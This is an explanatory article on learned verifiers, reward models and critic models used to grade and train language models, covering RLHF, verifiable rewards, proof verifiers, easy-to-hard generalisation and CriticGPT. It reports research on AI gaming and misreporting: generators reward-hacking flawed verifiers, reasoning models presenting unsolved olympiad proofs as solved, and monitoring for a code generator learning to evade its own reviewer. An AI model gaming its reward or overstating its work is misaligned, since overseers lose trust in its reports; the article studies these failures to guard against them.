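# Learned verifiers and critic models for tasks without deterministic checkers

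## What a learned verifier is and why some tasks need one

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model trained to judge whether a piece of work is correct. The work usually comes from another model, the generator, and may be a mathematical proof, a long written answer or a computer program. Developers use learned verifiers to grade work and to pick the best of several attempts. They also use them in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A learned verifier can supply the reward for tasks that no ordinary program can grade.

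The remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5 is 1, so a program can grade attempts at this problem by checking whether each final answer is 1. It can't grade a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose this way. The statement to be proved is given in the question, so good and bad attempts end with the same conclusion, and the program can't compare the text with a reference proof because two correct proofs may not share a sentence. Grading a proof requires checking the steps that lead to the conclusion.

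The program in the first case is a deterministic checker, which returns the same verdict every time, ideally the correct one. Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, are another example. In practice, these checkers can make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes programs that treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers and test suites that pass broken code. Rejecting correct work is a false negative, and accepting wrong work is a false positive.

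Proofs also have a deterministic checker. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. But a person or a model must first translate both the problem and the proof into that language. Lean then checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi note that it doesn't check whether that statement captures the problem its author had in mind.

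Many tasks fall in between because they have an answer key, but matching answers against it is hard. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions, which can be written in many equivalent ways. They collected 168 cases where a standard matching program, math-verify, disagreed with OpenAI's model o3 about whether an answer equalled the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. When a small model was trained on such problems, its average score across a set of benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 16.3 with math-verify supplying the reward, and to 31.8 with a strong language model supplying it. A much smaller learned verifier lowered the score to 9.5, so replacing a program with a model does not always help.

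### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two methods that learned verifiers draw on, and was used to train the original ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they have people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and they train a second model to predict such choices. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. The second model is called a reward model, as is any model whose score is used as the reward for training a generator.

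Call the prompt $x$, the response the person chose $y_c$ and the one they rejected $y_r$. The reward model $r_\phi$ assigns a number to each, and its training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The squeezed difference works as a predicted probability that a person would choose $y_c$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Once this training ends, people drop out of the loop, and a new response $y$ earns

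$$R_{\text{RLHF}}(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y),$$

usually less a penalty that grows as the generator drifts away from its starting point.

A reward model trained on human preferences can reward anything that people can compare, including qualities like tone and helpfulness that nobody could write a rule for. But its score only approximates human preference, which itself only approximates correctness. A confident proof with a gap in its reasoning may well score higher than one clearly marked as incomplete. Training also pushes the generator towards whatever responses the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it should track stays flat or falls.

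Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop and swaps the reward model for a deterministic checker. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The generator writes a response, a program extracts the final answer or runs the code, and the reward is

$$R_{\text{RLVR}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the reference answer or passes the tests,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

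*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues for scoring outputs with a program because it returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets developers know exactly what they are pushing the model towards. The guide recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible. *Tulu 3* reports that adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave noisier results than using the verifiable reward alone.

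RLVR needs an answer key or a test suite for every problem, which rules out most open-ended writing and all prose proofs. It also rewards only what the program checks. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so an answer-matching program gives full marks. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the true value is 1/3. RLVR reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the bad steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether the checker has made an error depends on the developer's aim. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for training a proof verifier: flawed reasoning can produce right answers, and theorem-proving problems often have no final answer to match. They add that models trained on final answers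 often accept flawed proofs.

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested the reasoning models of early 2025 on proof problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. Flawed logic was the most common fault, and o3-mini, one of the better models, repeatedly skipped essential steps by labelling them "trivial". An answer-matching reward would not have penalised these faults as long as the final answer was correct. Models have since become far better at olympiad proofs.

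An alternative is to ask a capable general-purpose model to grade the proofs. This sometimes works, but cost is one obstacle. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) considered building a benchmark from proof problems but found frontier models too expensive as graders at that scale. The cheaper models it tested were either inaccurate or biased towards the work of certain models, so it used problems with final answers instead.

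### Training the verifier by one method and the generator by the other

A proof has no short answer for a program to match, but a verdict on a proof does. This is the idea that most learned verifiers for reasoning rest on. Take a proof whose quality somebody has already established, and have a model read it, write an assessment and end with a score. A program can compare that score with the known label, so the verifier can learn by RLVR even though the generator cannot. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Where the label is $s$ and the verifier's score is $\hat{s}$, the verifier earned

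$$R_{\text{verifier}} = 1 - |\hat{s} - s|.$$

Aggarwal and colleagues used a blunter rule, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. In the second stage the generator attempts problems for which no label exists, and its reward is the learned score:

$$R_{\text{generator}}(x, y) = \hat{s}(x, y).$$

That has the same form as the reward in RLHF. The generator trains against the output of a model.

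A learned verifier is trained on labels of whether work is correct, rather than the preference labels used in RLHF. It also reasons at length before it scores, which the classic reward model does not do. Unlike RLVR, training a generator with a learned verifier does not require an answer key for each problem, and the score can cover the whole argument instead of only the final answer. A limited set of graded examples can therefore support training on an unlimited number of new problems, provided the verifier also grades those accurately.

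Learned verifiers share a weakness with RLHF, because their score is an approximation and a generator under training can find the places where it fails. The weakness of RLVR also remains, but now in the verifier's own training. The verifier's reward depends only on its verdict, so it can be right for the wrong reasons, as the pupil was with 16/64. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which concerns verifiers for images and text, warns that a model can earn a high reward this way by guessing or by following superficial patterns. If half the labels are "true" and half "false", tossing a coin earns half the maximum reward on average. A proof verifier might correctly reject a bad proof while citing a fault that does not exist. One response is meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a verifier reports exist and justify its score. The training of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a production language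 model, includes something close to this for a judge of preferences. Another model cuts the judge's reward when it reaches the right preference through flawed logic.

Many current systems run both stages with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the model in training writes a group of attempts, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts out of eight earn 1 and the others earn 0, the two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. GRPO makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the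 model learns nothing from them. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network to predict the expected reward. The literature calls this network a "critic", although it does not critique anyone's work. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves computing power. It takes each reward as given, so it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, whether or not the reward was deserved.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran the two-stage procedure on competition mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, as the generator. They collected 16 of its responses to each problem in a set and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, label them right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B to reproduce those labels as the judge, and used this judge, without reference answers, to train the generator on 3,000 problems. The scores below are averages over five mathematics competitions.

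| What rewarded the generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best of three ready-made RLHF-style reward models | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, without judge training | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, trained on its own responses | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, without judge training | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained on responses from the larger Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
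| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained on the generator's responses | 43.4 |

Most of the improvement came from using a large model that reasons before it scores. Training that model as a judge added about 1.5 points, and training it on another model's responses lowered the score by about as much. These competitions are small, so differences of a point or two should be treated with caution. The labels came from a model, so a judge that learns to reproduce them also learns their mistakes. In other work, researchers have taken labels from human experts, errors they planted themselves and formal proof checkers.

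### What a verifier can return

A verdict can be a single score for the whole piece of work, but it need not be. A critic is a model trained to say what is wrong with a piece of work, and many learned verifiers are also critics, because they list faults before giving a score. A process reward model judges each step of a solution separately. Labels for single steps are expensive when people write them, and one widely copied shortcut, Math-Shepherd, avoids the expense. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe it, a model continues the solution $N$ times from a given step, and the label for that step is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer $y^*$:

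$$\text{label} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y_j = y^*\}.$$

If 12 of 16 continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.75. The method still depends on a final answer, so it cannot label the steps of a proof, and it scores a wrong step too highly if the model often recovers from it.

When work can be good in several separate ways, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with points that a model uses to grade it. In the usual setup, described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the reward is a weighted combination of those verdicts, with negative weights for behaviour the developer wants to discourage. Each criterion poses a narrower question than "is this good?", but a model still has to answer it.

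Verifiers are also useful outside training. In best-of-N selection, the generator produces $N$ candidates and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. A false negative does little harm if another good candidate still scores high, but a single false positive with the top score makes the system return a wrong answer even when other candidates are correct.

In training, accepting wrong responses and rejecting correct ones both shrink the difference in average reward between good and bad work. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with known answers, where a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If accepted responses receive a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, a correct response would receive 0.84 on average and a wrong one 0.34, a difference of 0.50. The rule-based checker in the same comparison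 rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, for a difference of 0.90. This difference drives learning in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The calculation assumes that errors fall at random, and errors that the generator can learn to trigger are a more serious problem.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

None of this would help much if judging a proof were as hard as writing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku can be checked much faster than it can be solved. Engineers took years to write a website such as Instagram, but anyone can see whether it works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that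 help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Prose proofs do well on the first property, but checking them is slow and hard to scale when mathematicians do it. A learned verifier makes checking fast and repeatable, but its verdicts are noisier.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a more specific argument for proofs, which it describes as paths from assumptions to a conclusion. A generator has to find the whole path, while a verifier only has to check that each link holds. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests the same asymmetry on the puzzle of finding a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no fast general method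 for finding one exists unless P = NP. Models of about one billion parameters learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce any valid ones.

Prose proofs fit this picture only partly because they leave steps out. A verifier that encounters the word "trivial" may have to construct the missing argument before it can judge whether the step holds. Wei himself gives examples where checking is harder than producing. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that takes a sentence to propose takes years to test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a reason. When a question has many acceptable answers, the generator needs to produce only one of them, while the verifier has to be able to tell any acceptable answer from an unacceptable one.

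So the advantage has to be measured for a particular model on a particular task. Researchers call it the generation–verification gap, the amount by which judging a solution is easier for a given model than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a version of it that can be computed. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$,

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f),$$

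where $J$ is average quality, here the share of correct answers. If a model is right 40% of the time, and 55% of the answers its verifier keeps are right, the gap is 15 points.

Song and colleagues found that filtering its own solutions does not always help a model, even when checking is easier than solving. On 4-by-4 sudoku, where checking is easier, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained nothing from filtering, while the 72-billion-parameter version gained 17 points on a starting accuracy of about 9%. On trivia questions the gain stayed below one point at every size, presumably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot check it either. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate that explanation in *The Future of Facts*. They taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, though the gap usually closed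 as training went on. The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues mostly tested recognition of answers supplied from outside, while Song and colleagues had models filter their own output, where the wrong answers are ones the model was already likely to produce.

The gap also changes as models improve. Song and colleagues found that it widens with a stronger verifier and narrows with a stronger generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, which probably explains the narrowing. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses at first but only 17% once the generator was stronger. A verifier that isn't updated while its generator trains can therefore lose its advantage even if nobody tries to fool it.

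Using one model in both roles does not avoid this. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, judge training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10 points but barely changed the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model judging its own responses. Shao and colleagues thought existing models lacked the gap for proofs in ordinary language, and set out to create one by training.

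## Evaluators trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

A learned verifier needs labelled examples, and good labels are scarcest for the hardest problems. Many people can mark school algebra, but few can mark a research proof, and open problems have no marked solutions. Easy-to-hard generalisation is the ability of a model trained on easy problems, where labels are reliable, to perform well on harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with verifiers, which they call evaluators. They expected evaluators to generalise to harder problems better than generators, because judging a solution is often easier than writing one.

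Easy-to-hard generalisation differs from the similar-sounding weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak model labels the hard task, with some mistakes, and researchers hope that a stronger model trained on those labels will outperform the weak one. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are trustworthy but none of them cover the hard task, so the danger is that the model will judge unfamiliar problems badly.

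### Three evaluators and a weighted vote

The test used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. They fine-tuned Llemma, an open mathematics model with versions of 7 and 34 billion parameters, on worked solutions to the easy problems, and trained evaluators on the same levels. They tested both the fine-tuned models and the evaluators on MATH500, a held-out set of 500 problems from all five levels.

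They compared three kinds of evaluator. An outcome reward model learns from whether each solution's final answer was right. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, which in one set of experiments came from PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions whose steps people had marked. The combined evaluator trains on both kinds of data. On balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%, the 7B combined evaluator judged 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of whole solutions correctly. The outcome model was worse at judging steps (64.3%), and the process model was worse at judging whole solutions (63.5%).

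An evaluator that misjudges a quarter of solutions can still be useful if its verdicts are pooled over many attempts. Suppose solution $i$ ends in answer $a_i$, and the evaluator gives its step $k$ a probability $p_{i,k}$ of being correct. Weighted voting multiplies the step scores within each solution, adds up the results for all solutions that share an answer, and picks the answer with the largest total:

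$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \; \prod_k p_{i,k}.$$

One level-5 problem describes a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and asks for the hallway's length. The most common answer, 36 metres, got 139 votes and comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 as if both were in the same unit. The correct answer, 10 metres, got 99 votes. Majority voting would have returned 36, but weighted voting favoured 10, with a total of 23.7 against 11.3.

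With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34B model reached 52.5% on MATH500 this way. It scored 24.8% with a single attempt, but a plain majority vote over 256 attempts raised that to 46.0% without an evaluator, so the evaluator probably contributed no more than 6.5 points. The evaluator's advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard problems than on the easy ones, which is the study's best evidence that its judgement transferred.

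The effect also appeared in programming, on a smaller scale. An evaluator trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs written by a 34B code model. The share of interview-level problems solved rose from 6.0% with a single attempt to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved rose from one to three out of 100.

### Using the evaluator as a reward

Sun and colleagues then trained the 7B generator against the process evaluator, using questions from all five levels. The evaluator's score was the only reward on hard questions, while on easy questions the generator also earned a reward for a correct final answer. The researchers tried both PPO and iterative DPO, which trains on pairs of solutions and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. For the runs below, the step labels came from Math-Shepherd's automatic method instead of people. The scores are percentages on MATH500.

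| Training after fine-tuning | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO, final answers for easy questions | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO, final answers for all questions | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| PPO, all questions, evaluator plus easy answers | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO, easy questions only, evaluator plus easy answers | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO, all questions, evaluator plus easy answers | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

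Training with supervision on easy problems alone beat training on final answers from all five levels, 34.0% to 31.2%. With PRM800K as the training data, the margin was wider, 29.4% to 25.6%. Giving PPO the answers to hard questions made its results worse. A plausible reason is that a 7B model seldom solves a hard problem, and when it does reach the right answer, its reasoning may be bad.

The breakdown by level supports the idea less strongly. The scores imply that 262 of the 500 problems are hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% amounts to three more hard problems solved, compared with 23 more easy ones. DPO reached 34.0% without attempting any hard questions during training, so its improvement can't have come from the evaluator's grading of hard work. Its score dropped to 29.2% when hard questions were added. No PPO run used the evaluator on easy questions alone, so PPO's gain may also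 have come from better feedback on easy problems.

These scores are now out of date. By April 2025, Shi and Jin had reached 93% on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, by pairing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a trained verifier (*Heimdall*, 2025). Newer models have since saturated benchmarks like MATH500.

### How transfer changes with the size of the gap

Two months before Sun and colleagues' paper, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had studied the same jump in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

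$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

The measure compares accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data and without training. If an untrained model scores 50%, a model trained on hard data 60% and one trained on easy data 58%, easy data recovers 80% of the gap between the first two. On science questions, trivia and word problems, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%, sometimes with only ten easy examples in the prompt. Easy data could even be the better choice when labels were noisy, for example when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

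Hase and colleagues suspect that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it anything new. If the same is true of evaluators, easy labels can only bring out an ability to judge hard work that the model already has. Training also seemed to help less when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science and mathematics, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, while third-grade questions recovered 57%.

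Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much sharper limits. They argue that earlier studies had relied on people's ideas of difficulty, which can differ from what is hard for a model. In MATH, for instance, the number of reasoning steps in a solution had almost no correlation with how often models failed (−0.08). They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models with a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

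$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

They sorted each of six datasets into ten bins by $\beta$, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer weakened as the distance between bins grew, and across large gaps fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse.

Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to both 2024 papers. It applies directly to Hase and colleagues, but only partly to Sun and colleagues, whose main claim was about evaluators, because Kordi's team fine-tuned only models that answer questions. The complaint about human difficulty ratings barely weakens the MATH experiment, since levels 4–5 were also harder for Llemma, which scored 14.9% on them and 44.1% on the easier levels. The more serious problem is that levels 4–5 are only the next step up from levels 1–3, and in every one of these studies transfer works best when the gap in difficulty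 is small.

### Verifiers on problems far above their training

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, tested a larger gap in difficulty. They trained verifiers based on Gemma 2, a 9B open model, only on grade-school word problems, then used them to pick the best of 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Accuracy rose from 28%, the generator's score on a single attempt, to 44.6%, which also beat majority voting. On multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 53.5%.

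Their verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which helped more on harder problems. It beat a verifier that only outputs a score by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. In one example, a solution expands $-1 + 3(x-8)/2$ and gets a constant term of $-23/2$ instead of $-13$. The score-only verifier gave it 0.83. The reasoning verifier redid the line and found the error, although its score, averaged over repeated checks, was still 0.44. The problem, about the equation of a line, was outside its training, but the arithmetic was not. The method may work because hard problems often consist of familiar steps in a longer or less obvious arrangement, and a verifier that has learned to check steps can check many of them.

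Choosing among 32 candidates is a relatively easy test, however, because the verifier only has to rank a good solution above the bad ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which a 7B verifier trained on PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH, had to locate the error in flawed solutions and recognise correct ones. The problem sets below are ordered from easiest to hardest, and F1 combines the percentages for the two tasks.

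| Source of the problems | Errors located | Correct solutions recognised | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 68.2 |
| MATH (the training problems' source) | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 29.8% | 86.1% | 44.3 |

On olympiad problems, the verifier still recognises most correct solutions but misses more of the errors than it does on easier problems. In some of these misses it points to the wrong step, and in the rest it accepts the flawed solution as correct.

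The size of the decline depends on the verifier. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that one 7B verifier, Skywork-PRM, fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while another, based on Math-Shepherd, fell from 47.9 to 23.8. Skywork-PRM was much better on the easy problems but slightly worse on the hardest, so a score on easy problems is a poor guide to which verifier to trust on hard ones.

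*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps, which appear when a different model writes the solutions. The MATH experiment mostly avoided unfamiliar steps because its generator and evaluators had learned from the same datasets. A verifier meant for hard problems will probably also have to judge solutions from a stronger generator, so both the questions and the steps are likely to be unfamiliar.

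Depending on its training examples, a verifier can also learn a shortcut that fails on hard problems. Shi and Jin trained their verifier by reinforcement learning on competition problems with known answers, excluding problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Including those problems lets a verifier do well by guessing that solutions to easy problems are correct and solutions to hard ones are wrong. Training on the filtered set raised the verifier's accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%, and training on the unfiltered set did worse. They also found that problems that are hard to solve are not always hard to verify. On one problem that the generator solved 67% of the time, the verifier misjudged 17 of 64 solutions.

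### When nobody can check the answer afterwards

All the hard mathematics problems in these tests had answers that researchers could check, even if the training did not use them. Sun and colleagues also used short answers for more than the final scoring. Weighted voting groups solutions by their answers, so it cannot choose between attempts that are all proofs of the same statement. Best-of-N selection would still be possible, but it performed worse than weighted voting in their tests. The researchers also chose which version of each trained generator to keep by its accuracy on 500 validation problems drawn from all five levels. This means they used some answers to hard problems to decide when to stop training, although the evaluator never saw those answers. On a task without answers, they could not have used this check to notice that the generator had started to exploit the evaluator.

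One can reasonably argue that it matters little whether the hard problems used for testing have known answers. The evaluator judged the solutions without seeing the answer key, and the lack of a key does not in itself make a solution harder to judge. If accuracy declines gradually as problems get harder, developers could measure the decline on problems with known answers and extrapolate to problems without them.

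The weak point of that argument is that problems with short answers may be easier to verify for reasons other than difficulty. Shi and Jin observed their verifier checking solutions both forward, step by step, and backward, by testing whether a result fit the conditions of the problem, as one checks the solution of an equation by substituting it back in. A prose proof usually has no number to substitute, so the verifier has to rely on forward checking, which works less well when steps are missing or unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on an easy substitute removes the need to evaluate the hard task only if transfer is predictable, and that confirming this requires some way to evaluate the hard task.

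Human checks can partly show whether a verifier trained on easy problems works on hard ones, but they are expensive. Shi and Jin trained a verifier only on problems with explicit answers, then asked experts to examine its work on difficult proofs. The verifier found most of the issues. This result is more encouraging than Shao and colleagues' observation that models trained on final answers often accept flawed proofs. The difference may be that Shi and Jin's model was trained specifically to judge. But a proof grader must also accept sound proofs, and a high detection rate for faults doesn't show that it does. Other projects attempt different kinds of transfer, from checkable tasks to subjective ones for the language model Kimi K2, and from formal proof checks to informal proofs in *LeanPRM* (2026).

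Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied failures that could go unnoticed. For their easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to judge much harder material. It separated safe computer commands from malicious ones surprisingly well. With a 70B model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one about 87% of the time.

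The probe was much less reliable when the data contained a feature more conspicuous than truth. On politicians' statements, its judgments of factual correctness tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. When the test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the probe was about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. The methods that learned without any labels mostly had the same faults. Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures only because they had the true labels, and they warn that in real use such a failure might go unnoticed until it did serious damage. None of their methods let the model write out its reasoning before judging, so verifiers that do may be less prone to these errors.

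## Critics trained on planted errors or on whether their advice helps

Developers can also create labels by inserting errors into good work, such as a program or a proof. Because they know where each error is, they can check whether a critic has found it without grading the whole piece. Inserting an error is usually easier than spotting one, so a fairly weak author can create training examples for a strong critic. Another approach, which needs no labelled errors, has a model revise its work after reading a critique and rewards the critic if the revision is good.

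### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors to train CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code, with instructions to use bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

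The contractor who planted a bug then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one mentioned the bug and its overall quality. Ordinary RLHF trained CriticGPT on the overall ratings, so its reward predicted how humans would rate a critique and didn't directly check whether the critique had found the bug. Planting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew of a specific bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests on both planted and natural bugs.

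For comparison, contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT found far more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT without critic training. On code with planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with bugs ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely beat the models. The contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved.

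CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the critique $c$ with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda\, h(c),$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score and $h(c)$ is the number of passages the critique comments on. A larger $\lambda$ selects longer critiques, which find more real problems and invent more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole of RLHF at each setting. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, mostly by deleting comments. *DeepSeekMath-V2* later made invented faults a training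 target, through meta-verification.

The critic was also useful on tasks other than code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem warranted a substantially lower rating. A second contractor working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" examples. The comparison slightly favors the critiques because the 24% covers only examples that the critic had picked out. About three quarters of the problems the critic reported did not lead to a much lower rating.

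### What replaced it

By December 2025 OpenAI regarded CriticGPT as a research prototype. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. CriticGPT saw only a question and a short piece of code. Its successor, a reviewer built into OpenAI's Codex coding models, can read the entire codebase and run the code, which helped it catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. As of October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

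The new reviewer gives up some real bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste two hours is worth making if it has more than about a 12% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, the chance must be above 50%.

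For a verifier that supplies rewards during training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance: it should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is over-sensitive, and it can use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. They warn against using one model for both jobs, because a generator trained to satisfy an over-sensitive verifier may become too cautious. Inside OpenAI, code authors made changes in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on code written by Codex. The reviewer and the Codex generator are the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues monitor this comparison for signs that the generator is learning to evade its own checks. They have not seen any, but a code change is only a rough sign that the comment was correct.

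### A model that writes the errors

Contractors are slow and expensive, and McAleese and colleagues suggested that a model could plant the errors instead. Another OpenAI team, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, was already training such a model for *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The paper builds on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues for training a model to write answers that a weaker model can check. Its main aim is legibility, or how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right.

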